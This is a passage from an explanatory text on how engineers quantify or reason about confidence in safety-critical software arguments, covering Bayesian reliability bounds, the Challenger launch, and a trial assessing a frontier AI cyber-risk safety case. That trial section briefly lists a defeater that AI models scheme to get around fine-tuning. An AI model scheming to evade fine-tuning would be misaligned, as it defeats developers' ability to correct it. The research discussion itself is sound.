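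Engineers could instead make worst-case assumptions. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examined reasoning that arose in the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The original target for its protection software was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. Regulators accepted the system because a review of the whole plant showed that one failure in 1,000 demands would be sufficient. At one stage, people seemed to argue that reasonable confidence in the stronger figure made it safe to treat the weaker one as true.

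To see when this works, let y be the claimed limit on the probability of failure per demand and x the doubt about the claim. In the worst case, the system fails with probability y if the claim is true and on every demand if it is false. The overall probability of failure on a demand is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x.

This limit can never be lower than the doubt, x. To safely claim a failure probability of one in 1,000, an expert would need about 99.91 percent confidence that it is no higher than one in 10,000. If an expert has 99 percent confidence in a claim of one in a billion, the limit is still about one in 100.

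A short period of successful operation lowers the worst-case probability of failure considerably, because it rules out a system that fails on every demand. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst-case probability of failure on the next demand falls from 0.010495 before any tests to 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure. More tests can never bring it below 0.0005, because the expert has given no reason to think the true value is lower.

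### What testing can show

Testing alone can support modest targets. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, handling 4,602 representative demands without failure justifies 99 percent confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

As we saw at the start, a target of one failure in a billion hours would take about a billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini showed why in 1993. If a system has run for T hours without failure, and an assessor starts with no other information, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

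T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a one in a million chance of running another billion. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those beliefs. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours, an assessor essentially has to believe it beforehand.

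Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns too, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one command and control system, the total running time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average time to the next one. By the 130th failure, this ratio had risen to 70. Faster computers have since made far more simulated testing possible, but Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that trust in the simulation and the test oracle then becomes the limit.

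### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers of critical systems rarely start with no other information. They have followed demanding practices and checked the design, often with proofs. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this work says little about any particular failure rate, but can support the claim that the software has no critical faults at all. If p is the probability of that claim and q is the probability that a faulty system fails on any one demand, the chance of surviving n demands is

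p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n.

The result never drops below p, however large n becomes. Bloomfield and Rushby think this explains aircraft certification better than the figure of one in a billion per hour, which no credible values of p and q can produce. The underlying rule is that catastrophic failures are "not anticipated to occur" during the life of all airplanes of one type, and 90 percent confidence that there are no critical faults might satisfy it. But regulators who approved ten types on this basis should expect one to have such faults. They would still want to know q, the unknown risk from the earlier formula.

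Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, found a way to do without it. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, makes four assumptions:

- The demands are independent of each other and typical of real use.
- The system has handled every demand so far correctly.
- Its probability of failure per demand does not change.
- The assessor can state p, but need not say anything about q.

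By Bayes' theorem, if the system has survived n demands, the chance that it will survive m more is

[p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^(n+m)] / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n].

Strigini and Povyakalo proved that there is a value of q that makes this chance as low as possible, and that no more complicated set of beliefs about q can make it lower. Suppose p is 90 percent, the system has survived 1,000 demands and it will face 1,000 more:

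| Failure probability per demand, if faulty (q) | Chance that a faulty system survives the first 1,000 | Chance of failure in the next 1,000, given past success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,400 | 49% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 0.1% |

A system that failed often would almost certainly have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the next 1,000 demands as well. The chance of survival is lowest when the system fails about once in 1,400 demands, and even then it is 97.4 percent. Strigini and Povyakalo report this result as "more than 95%", and give a figure above 80 percent if p is only 50 percent.

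The guarantee depends on p and on how the number of future demands compares with the number already survived. Their formula gives these minimum chances of survival:

| Confidence that there are no critical faults (p) | A tenth as many future demands | As many | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.4% | 82.8% | 59.6% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| 95% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 96.4% |

Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, while an airliner type may make more than 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that regulators initially need assurance only for the first few months and a small fleet, and that each period without a critical failure then supports a prediction for the next, longer one. This account of how confidence grows is plausible, but a prior of 90 percent leaves a worst-case chance of about 7 percent of a critical failure in the first 10,000 flights. Certification would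 therefore need either a higher prior or evidence that q is small.

### What the assumptions cost

Working with the worst case requires more testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares it with a common way of expressing ignorance, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. To show a 99 percent chance of surviving 46 more demands, an assessor who starts from that belief needs 4,602 successful tests. An assessor who adopts only three broad features of the belief, and assumes the worst about everything else, needs 46,861. The even spread leads to optimistic conclusions because a few successes rule out most of the range, although its average failure probability of one half looks pessimistic.

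A prior that is the worst case for one question may not be the worst for another. An assessor therefore cannot work out the chance of surviving the next thousand demands from the worst-case probability of failure on the next one, and has to find the worst-case prior again for the thousand.

A single critical failure reduces the probability that the system has no critical faults to zero, so the guarantee no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as an advantage. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the cause, and the repaired version is a new product that needs a new prior.

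The independence of the tests is harder to defend, because one success may make the next more likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes conditions in which doubts about independence barely change the conservative result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes other conditions, in which confidence that the failure probability is below a required limit eventually falls as successful runs accumulate. A very long run of successes may reflect the dependence between tests more than the quality of the system.

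### Where the prior comes from

The most serious objection is that the calculation starts from p, which is an assessor's judgement, in numerical form, that the argument is good enough. The calculation was supposed to improve on that judgement. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged that their rules at the time for calculating confidence might not easily produce the 90 percent that conservative Bayesian inference needs for useful results. They expected people to settle the matter by weighing the case as a whole.

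There is little reason to think people can do this accurately. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts estimate probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Software assessors see few products and rarely find out how reliable the good ones were.

A manufacturer's record could provide a firmer basis. Littlewood and Strigini use the formula (n + 1) / (n + 2) for the chance that a development method succeeds next time, if it has succeeded all n times so far and we knew nothing about it beforehand. Eight successes would give 90 percent. But the ninth product has to resemble the first eight, and nobody can be certain that those had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest replacing "no faults" with a failure probability very close to zero, which long service can support.

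The method needs only one number from the assessor, p, and assumes the worst about everything else. This limits the harm from bad judgements about q, but an inflated value of p still inflates the guarantee. Suppose an assessor puts p at 90 percent when the evidence justifies only 50. If a reactor's shutdown system has passed 1,000 tests and will face 100 demands in its lifetime, the guarantee comes out at 99.6 percent when it should be 97.4. For an airliner type about to make ten times as many flights as it has made so far, it comes out at 92.7 percent when it should be 59.6. The worst-case method therefore protects well against an inflated p when tests greatly outnumber future demands, but much less well when tests are scarce.

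A regulator can also run the calculation in reverse. To guarantee a 99 percent chance of surviving as many demands again, p has to be at least 96 percent. The regulator can then ask the developers what justifies that much confidence, without having to choose a number first. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed testing experimentally whether such confidence predicts reliable operation. They pointed out that counting faults or failures would not work for safety-critical software, because nobody expects to find any.

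## Judging an argument without a number

Every method of calculating confidence starts from someone's judgements about the evidence. Some engineers therefore want assessors to focus on those judgements and record a verdict with reasons instead of a number.

### Reasons and decimals

A number does not show how anyone arrived at it. Two assessors may both write 0.9, one after reading test reports for a month and the other by guessing. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues point out in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (2025) that readers have to assess the knowledge behind a figure separately, and that information about this knowledge is lost when a formula combines the figure with others.

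The considerations may also lack a common scale. An assessor might have to weigh a gap in test coverage, a vaguely worded requirement and an inexperienced design team. Each is a reason for caution, but there is no agreed way to work out how much extra coverage makes up for vague wording. Bloomfield and Rushby held in 2024 that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. Assessors still have to make a single decision, and the lack of a common scale makes that harder whether or not they use numbers.

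Assessors can defend a reason more easily than a numerical confidence level. Suppose an inquiry asks why an assessor trusted the test oracle. If the assessor answers that a second team checked it against the specification, the inquiry can investigate that claim. It can investigate a confidence level of 0.97 only if the assessor explains why the figure wasn't 0.9, and that explanation will consist of reasons like the second team's check.

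### The Challenger launch

Precise figures can also lead people to dismiss a concern that deserves attention. Bloomfield and Rushby use the Challenger disaster as an example, but the testimony about the launch decision shows a related danger, that people may discount a concern because nobody can put a number on it.

On January 27, 1986, the day before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18 degrees Fahrenheit overnight. Their company made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber seals called O-rings. One engineer later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the forecast was "way below our data base". The company first advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 degrees.

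In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, the engineer Roger Boisjoly recalled that NASA asked him several times during that evening's teleconference to quantify his concerns. He said he could not, because he had only the data he had already presented. His colleague Allan McDonald told the commission that the data were not conclusive, but that some of them were "going in the wrong direction". According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials later said they had rejected the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together". Thiokol's managers reversed their position, although their engineers still objected. The shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

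The engineers had good reason for concern because nobody knew how the seals would behave in such cold. Asking them for a number put them at a disadvantage because this lack of knowledge was what worried them. Under the marking rules of Assurance 2.0, their unanswered doubt would have left the safety claim unsupported. Still, a rough number might have helped them, since even a 1 in 20 chance of losing the crew would have been a compelling reason to wait.

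People also understood the same words differently that day. After an earlier teleconference, Judson Lovingood of NASA understood that Thiokol was recommending a delay, but his colleague Stanley Reinartz, who was on the same call, thought the company was only raising questions to look into. Reinartz decided not to inform the next level of management. The commission concluded that the people who approved the launch would very probably have decided against it if they had known all the facts.

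### A "fair chance" in Cuba

The Bay of Pigs invasion is the usual example of the trouble vague words can cause. In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a CIA plan to land about 1,000 Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. In a memorandum that gave no odds, they told the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the plan, wrote in a document quoted by the A-Mark Foundation that the force had "a good chance of overthrowing" Castro. A reader can't tell from these words alone whether Bissell was more optimistic than the Joint Chiefs.

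The memorandum confirms the phrase, but the claim that its readers understood it differently comes from later accounts such as Spiegelhalter's.

The Joint Chiefs also gave their reasons. They called the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and wrote that ultimate success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. They had judged the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports. A reader who saw these reasons knew much more than one who saw only "fair chance".

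A percentage would have been less ambiguous than the phrase, but it could have hidden how much the plan depended on an uprising. Suppose the plan had a 60 percent chance of success with an uprising and a 5 percent chance without one, and the chance of an uprising was 50 percent. The overall chance of success would have been about 33 percent. That figure alone wouldn't have shown the dependence, and any one-line summary, in words or numbers, has the same weakness.

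### Counting the doubts that people have removed

Goodenough and colleagues propose that confidence in a claim should grow as people remove reasons for doubting it. This idea goes back to Francis Bacon, and its use in safety cases is now called eliminative argumentation. The assessor starts with a claim and its evidence, lists the reasons for doubt, checks which ones the evidence removes, and reports the number removed out of the number listed.

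In their example, a program has four blocks of code, and one successful test has run three of them. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that makes the program fail every time the faulty code runs.

| Reasons for doubt | Listed | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| There is such an error in block 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Running every block successfully might not rule out such errors | 1 | 1 |
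| The test oracle is wrong, the results are for another version, or the record of which blocks ran is wrong | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **4** |

Goodenough and colleagues write this result as 4/8 and, following L. Jonathan Cohen, call it a Baconian probability. They treat the eight doubts as independent, but three of the four removals rely on the test, and nobody has yet shown that the test can be trusted. If the test's oracle is wrong, only one doubt has been removed.

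A score of 8/10 means that eight of ten doubts have been cleared, not that the claim is 80 percent likely to be true. Suppose each block in the four-block program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an egregious error, independently of the others. Before testing, the program has a 99.6 percent chance of being free of such errors. Clearing three blocks raises the score for the doubts about the blocks from 0/4 to 3/4, but it raises this probability only to 99.9 percent, assuming the test can be trusted.

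The scores also follow different rules from probabilities. A score of 0/10 means that nobody has removed any of the doubts, not that the claim is false. A score of 8/10 leaves two doubts while 4/5 leaves one, so the two scores are not the same.

The most serious objection is that people can add or split doubts at will. Goodenough and colleagues show this with their own program, which has two paths. Developers could list one doubt for each path instead of one for each block. The same test would then score 1/2 instead of 3/4, although one doubt remains either way. Developers could also list eight trivial doubts and remove them all, raising a score of 4/8 to 12/16. Goodenough and colleagues therefore say that these scores cannot be used to compare different arguments.

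Cohen's own grades had a firmer basis, because a hypothesis with a higher grade had passed every test a lower-graded rival had passed. A score of 4/8 could mean that any four of the eight doubts were removed. Even when two cases share a list of doubts, one is clearly stronger only if its developers have removed every doubt the other team removed and at least one more.

The list is therefore more useful than the score. It shows that the team needs to test block 3 and check the test evidence, but not which to do first. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that some doubts are more likely or more important than others, and that the score should eventually reflect this. But somebody would then have to assign weights to the doubts and justify them.

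When developers cannot remove a doubt, Goodenough and colleagues advise them to fix the system or narrow the claim. If a system sometimes fails in the cold, for example, they can claim only that it works above freezing. Thiokol's engineers proposed a similar restriction, a limit of 53 degrees.

### A separate argument about confidence

Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, divide the case into two arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The confidence argument explains why people should believe the safety argument. (Patrick Graydon, one of the four authors, later co-wrote the NASA study.)

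The developers go through the safety argument and mark each reasoning step, piece of background information and item of evidence it relies on. For each one, they explain why it deserves belief and list the "assurance deficits", the gaps in knowledge that prevent complete confidence. They can reduce a deficit by changing the system's design, restricting its use, adding another line of argument or collecting more evidence. They then have to justify accepting any deficits that remain. The result is a second written argument, which assessors can review alongside the first.

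One of their examples is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. The word processor might have corrupted the document, or a patient might have altered the pump so that the document no longer describes it. For each deficit, the developers ask how likely it is that evidence against the safety argument exists, and how much the rest of the argument depends on the point. They accept the risk of corruption because nobody has reported such a fault in the word processor and tests of the finished pump would probably expose an error in the document. They accept the risk of tampering because nobody has reported it and the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

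These explanations are better than stating a confidence of 0.98 in the document, since a reviewer can look for fault reports or find out what the pump's checks detect. But the developers still make judgments of degree when they accept a deficit if contrary evidence is "sufficiently unlikely" to exist or if the argument's sensitivity to it is "acceptably low". Each phrase sets a cutoff on an unwritten ordinal scale. Hawkins and colleagues agree that confidence can in principle be quantified, but want people to reason about the sources of uncertainty first.

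For large cases, they suggest writing confidence arguments first for the parts that do most to reduce risk. SCSC, which adopted the approach in its 2021 guidance, gives priority to assertions that are critical, unusual or hard to support. These priorities help developers decide where to begin, but not how to choose between two cases whose remaining deficits are all acceptable, or how much to spend on each deficit.

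A team that wants approval may also write a reassuring confidence argument after the system is finished. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork exercises as weaknesses of current practice, and expects improving the process to help more than new notations.

### Doubts that people decide to accept

Assurance 2.0 also lets people accept doubts that they cannot remove. For example, engineers may design a system to survive two faults because experience suggests that this is enough, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to record such doubts and estimate the risk of each, meaning its likelihood multiplied by the harm it could do. They then sort the doubts into three classes:

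| Class | Risk | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt exceeds the threshold for concern | Remove the doubt or reduce its risk |
| Minor | A single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Count the doubts and keep their combined risk below the threshold |
| Negligible | Even many together stay below the threshold | Accept the doubts |

Experts set the threshold and judge the risks. The classes form an ordinal scale, which makes it clear that developers should deal with every significant doubt first. But the middle class requires more than a ranking or a word like "minor", because an assessor needs at least a rough idea of how large each risk is to explain why ten unresolved warnings might be acceptable when a hundred are not. Suppose the threshold is one in a million per year and each warning contributes one in 20 million. Ten warnings then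 add up to half the threshold, and a hundred add up to five times the threshold.

Bloomfield and colleagues explain that the tool marks a doubt false once people accept it. An accepted doubt therefore has the same mark as a refuted one, and the top claim can be marked true. Readers have to check the list of accepted doubts to tell the two apart.

The assessor finishes with a "sentencing statement", a written verdict on the case. After studying the case and the reviews, the assessor judges the system adequately safe or unsafe, or finds the case insufficient to decide. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest headings under which the assessor can explain the verdict:

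- their understanding of the system and of what depends on the decision;
- the reasoning from the evidence to the top claim, and whether the evidence is sufficient;
- the doubts they explored, and what evidence could disprove the claim;
- how they dealt with biases and fallacies.

The question about disproof is especially useful because it gives later readers something to look for. If an assessor writes that a single failure in cold weather would overturn the verdict, an engineer who sees such a failure knows to reopen the case.

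However, a signed statement may leave out the most important doubt. Since 1982, NASA had classified the booster seals as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Damage found in 1985 led to a formal restriction on further launches, but the booster project's manager waived it six times in a row. Yet the Presidential Commission found no mention of the seals in the signed certificates of flight readiness for Challenger, or in the "several inches of paper" from the readiness reviews. It also found that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as "an acceptable flight risk".

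Under Bloomfield and Rushby's headings, the people who signed would at least have had to describe the doubts they had explored. They could still have judged the doubt about the seals minor. The managers in charge of the boosters apparently believed they had an ample safety margin.

A sentencing statement can include a calculated confidence, but its main purpose is to make one person responsible for a decision and the reasons behind it. It does not rank cases, so two systems that both pass receive the same verdict.

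### Grading the knowledge behind a claim

Hafver and colleagues, most of whom work for the certification company DNV, ask how strong the knowledge behind each claim is. They build on work by Roger Flage and Terje Aven, who call knowledge strong only if four conditions hold: the assumptions are very reasonable, experts broadly agree, there are enough reliable data, and people understand the phenomena well enough to predict them.

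Hafver and colleagues adapt these conditions to assurance cases. For each claim at the bottom of the argument, the assessor asks whether the evidence:

- points consistently in one direction, after a search for contrary evidence;
- has an uncontroversial interpretation;
- comes from a trusted source;
- was obtained by a recognized method, correctly applied.

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the assessor marks the claim true or false, whichever the evidence supports. Otherwise the assessor marks it uncertain, unless somebody can control the matter well enough to treat the claim as an assumption. Logical rules then determine the top claim's mark from the marks below it.

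Their example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The developers want to show that it performs as well as experts who inspect the structure in person. On a set of test images, the tool found cracks about as well as experts looking at the same images, and the knowledge behind this result was strong. But nobody had ruled out that experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs, so the top claim was uncertain. Averaging confidence scores might have hidden this problem behind the good test results.

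If the side-claim is true, the parent claim takes its mark from the subclaims, so the parent claim can be marked false because a subclaim is false. This logical rule needs more care, because that inference is the fallacy of denying the antecedent unless the side-claim also establishes that the parent claim cannot be true when a subclaim is false. Assurance 2.0 avoids the fallacy by marking the parent claim unsupported.

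This procedure reduces an ordinal scale to a single cutoff. Data can be more or less plentiful and experts can agree more or less closely, but the assessor records only whether knowledge is strong enough. A case with one uncertain claim and a case with thirty can therefore get the same result. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should approve an argument while any uncertainty remains. Their list of uncertain claims shows developers what needs work, but not what to work on first.

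They mention that a probabilistic version of their rule could help set priorities:

P(parent) = P(subclaims) × P(side-claim) + 0.5 × (1 − P(side-claim)).

With 95 percent confidence in the subclaims and 90 percent in the side-claim, confidence in the parent claim is 90.5 percent. This calculation assigns the parent claim 50 percent confidence if the side-claim is false, to represent complete ignorance. Hafver and colleagues warn against using this version because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested their method on real cases.

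### Choosing between two cases

Suppose two suppliers each argue that their program has no unreachable code. Reviewers list five doubts about the first case, and the supplier removes four. The remaining doubt concerns twelve static-analysis warnings that a single engineer dismissed after reading the code. Reviewers list ten doubts about the second case, and the supplier removes eight. That leaves an unsigned test report and some warnings about coding style. An assessor might reach these results:

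| Procedure | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting removed doubts | 4/5 | 8/10 |
| Confidence argument | Acceptable, with reasons for tolerating the dismissed warnings | Acceptable, with reasons for tolerating the unsigned report and the style warnings |
| Classes of residual doubt | Twelve minor doubts, acceptable together | Negligible doubts only |
| Strength of knowledge | Uncertain, because the method of dismissing warnings is not good enough | Uncertain, because nobody can confirm who wrote the report |

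Only the classes of residual doubt rank the two cases. An assessor could also compare the remaining doubts directly. If the engineer wrongly dismissed a warning, the first program may contain unreachable code. The missing signature matters only if the tests were not run as reported. Most people would prefer the second case and could explain why without a number.

The choice would be harder if the first supplier also had a long record of clean programs. The assessor would then have to decide how much that record makes up for the dismissed warnings. A manager with a limited budget faces a similar problem, because knowing which of two doubts is worse is not enough to decide how to divide the money between them.

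### Weights that nobody wrote down

People who favor numbers reply that an assessor who makes such a choice has already weighted the considerations, but nobody else can check the weights if they are unstated. The implied weight is clearest in spending decisions. Suppose a second engineer could recheck the twelve warnings for $50,000 and would catch any mistake, and that an undetected mistake would cost $10 million. A manager who wants to minimize expected cost and declines the recheck is acting as if the chance of a mistake is below 0.5 percent.

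Suppose the same manager then pays $200,000 to remove another doubt that they consider equally likely and equally harmful. That makes sense only if the chance of harm is above 2 percent, so the two decisions conflict. Numerical estimates would have made the conflict easy to notice, while two explanations in words might both sound reasonable.

This reply is convincing for decisions about how to divide money or effort, but less so when an assessor is deciding whether to accept a case. An assessor who discovers that a necessary proof is worthless can reject the case without weighing it against anything else. Decisions also tend to reveal limits rather than exact weights. The manager's refusal to pay $50,000 implies a probability below 0.5 percent, but the manager may have no more definite opinion than that.

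Writing a weight down lets others check whether it is consistent with other decisions, but not whether it is correct. Several techniques in the NASA study used explicit weights and still gave good scores to arguments with a serious flaw. A written reason, such as the claim that nobody has reported patients tampering with their pumps, is often easier to check against the facts.

An assessor can give reasons first and then, where the decision depends on how likely a mistake is, add a rough limit such as "we think the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 200". A critic can then dispute both the reasons and the limit. Another competent assessor might still reach a different verdict from the same case, and only trials can show how often assessors agree.

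## How people perform when asked to assess an argument

The only way to find out how often assessors agree is to give several of them the same argument. Graydon and Holloway propose this as the first of three tests for any method of calculating confidence. If typical assessors using a method get very different results, the method is not measuring confidence. Passing proves little by itself, since a method that always returned "medium" would pass.

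The second test is that the result should not depend much on which argument the assessor receives, because different engineers will argue for the safety of the same system in different ways, many of them acceptable. The third test is that systems rated with more confidence should have fewer accidents and incidents in practice.

All of this applies to reasoned verdicts as well as to numbers. If one competent assessor finds an argument sound and another finds it unsound, at least one is wrong, and the developer's chance of approval depends on who reviews the case. Anyone who prefers a reasoned verdict to a calculation therefore needs to show that such verdicts pass the same tests.

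### Students judging single steps

Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski, whose technique multiplies confidence when a claim needs all its subclaims, ran an experiment with 31 master's students. As Graydon and Holloway describe it, the students worked in three groups of about ten, and each group judged one kind of argument step. They rated how strongly the premises supported the conclusion and chose a weight for each premise. The experimenters then told them how much confidence to place in the premises and asked them to rate their confidence in the conclusion on a five-point scale. The students judged some conclusions twice so the experimenters could check whether their answers were consistent.

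A student's two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 scale categories, depending on the kind of step. The student's answer typically differed from the formula's by 0.66 to 1.10 categories. These are root-mean-square figures, meaning the square root of the average squared difference. If every change was by one category, 0.62 means that students changed about 38 percent of their answers. Changing every answer by one category would give 1.00, slightly less than the 1.03 observed.

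The formula therefore seems to agree with the students about as well as they agree with themselves, but a formula that captured their settled opinions perfectly would agree with them more closely. Both of a student's answers vary at random, whereas the formula always gives the same result for the same inputs. If the random variation is independent and equally large in both answers, a perfect formula would differ from a single answer by only 0.44 to 0.73 categories.

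Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging but point out that Cyra and Górski used the same data to set the formula's parameters and to check it. The formula might fit only those examples, five for each kind of step. Experienced assessors might also judge the examples differently from students, and if most people misjudge such steps, a formula that agrees with them is wrong too.

The experiment also measured whether each student gave the same answer twice, which is a weaker condition than the first test requires. A student who is always too optimistic will meet it even if nobody else agrees with the answer.

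### What practitioners think of their methods

Sunil Nair and colleagues, whose checklist would have approved the incompetent engineers' hazard log, presented their technique to 21 safety experts and then surveyed them. Four strongly agreed that it would make assessments of safety evidence more accurate, nine agreed, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway give this little weight because survey participants often give the answer they think the researchers want, and because it is unclear whether experts can predict a method's accuracy without data on how it performs.

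For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases in industries such as cars, aviation and defense. The interviewees averaged 16 years of experience in assurance. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Five described checking whether the premises of each step in an argument supported its conclusion, much as Assurance 2.0 requires. Only two had calculated confidence for a real system.

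One participant's organization had written a safety case for each release of its product before it began looking for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems that the earlier cases had missed, around 12 of them hard to fix. This is good evidence that a procedure based on judgement can find real faults, although it is one person's recollection and nobody knows how many problems the organization still missed.

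Thirteen participants viewed numerical methods negatively, and one viewed them positively. The critics doubted the results and did not think people could reliably turn what they knew into numbers. One worried about having to defend a figure such as 86 percent to a regulator. Another asked whom to trust if two assessors entered completely different numbers.

However, 11 of the 13 critics had never used a numerical method on a real system, another had not heard of such methods before the interview, and the last one's experience was unclear. Two participants had used a numerical method. One found Bayesian networks useful, and the other gave no clear opinion. The interviews therefore help explain why practitioners avoid numerical methods, but they are not evidence that the methods fail.

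Participants had doubts about judgement too. Nine mentioned subjectivity as an obstacle, because different people reach different results whether or not they use numbers. One thought that engineers trust peer review too much, and some who used defeaters did not know when to stop looking for more. Seventeen said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but this finding has the same weakness as the Nair survey, because people judged a method's value without any measure of its accuracy. Diemert and colleagues also recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the sample may not represent the field.

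### A trial on an AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and five colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for an AI safety case. The template is for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, mainly because it is not capable enough. They looked for a systematic way to obtain probabilities that outsiders could reproduce.

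They chose the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and instructed each copy to play one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the copies' estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least between rounds.

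Barrett and colleagues first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the humans had more recent news. But good calibration does not require much knowledge. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered "40 percent" to every question would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which events were more likely.

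They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the safety case was to hold. The panel gave seven between 62 and 73 percent, including the objections that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that evaluators may bias their tests under pressure. It gave 19 percent to the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning. Across ten runs, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

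Barrett and colleagues see this consistency as an advantage, and it does make the procedure reproducible. But copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experts. The model also gave seven quite different objections almost the same probability, which is suspicious. It may give about two-thirds to any objection that sounds plausible. The defeaters, unlike the forecasting questions, had no known answers that could expose such a habit.

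Barrett and colleagues, not the panel, made up the probabilities for the argument about taking a dangerous AI function offline within a week, to illustrate the calculation. They assumed that the evidence justified 60, 90 and 80 percent confidence in timely detection, revision and removal, and gave the side-claims about that evidence 80, 90 and 70 percent. Multiplying each pair gives the 48, 81 and 56 percent used earlier. They put 80 percent on a further side-claim that the three steps follow one another without delay. Overall confidence was 17 percent by the product rule and zero by the sum of doubts. These results show what the rules produce when confidence is moderate, but they are not estimates of how quickly any real company would act.

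Barrett and colleagues also tried using confidence to decide which of two defeaters to investigate first. One was evidence that earlier attacks had gone undetected for weeks, and the other was evidence that companies under pressure ignore their shutdown procedures. They assumed that refuting the first would raise overall confidence by 8 percentage points and refuting the second would raise it by 3. For each defeater, they added this gain to the probability that the defeater holds and divided by the effort of investigating it:

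(0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 for the first, and (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85 for the second.

The first defeater therefore ranks first. Without the gains in confidence, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, and the ranking would be the same. The confidence calculation had almost no effect because the gains are so much smaller than the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues note this imbalance and recommend checking how much the choice of weights affects the result.

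They agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that such figures are useful only for comparisons. They were more positive about the process of producing the figures, since it makes people examine the logic, the objections and their own biases. They suggest that the most realistic aim may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks. This is plausible, but no second team reviewed the same case without estimating probabilities, so the study cannot show that estimating them helped.

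Barrett and colleagues also had trouble working out exactly what some of the claims meant. This matters for the first test because two assessors who read a claim differently may give different figures even if they agree about the evidence.

### How closely reviewers agree

A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is. If two assessors each accept nine cases in ten at random, they will agree about 82 percent of the time. Researchers therefore often report a statistic called kappa, which corrects for chance:

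κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse.

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) calculated kappa for two safety experts who had rated 171 defeaters in an earlier study. A language model had generated the defeaters for two safety cases, one for adaptive cruise control in cars and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. The experts gave each defeater 0, 1 or 2 points for how well it stated what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered.

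| What the experts rated | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw was | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it was | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it mattered | −0.02 | 0.15 |

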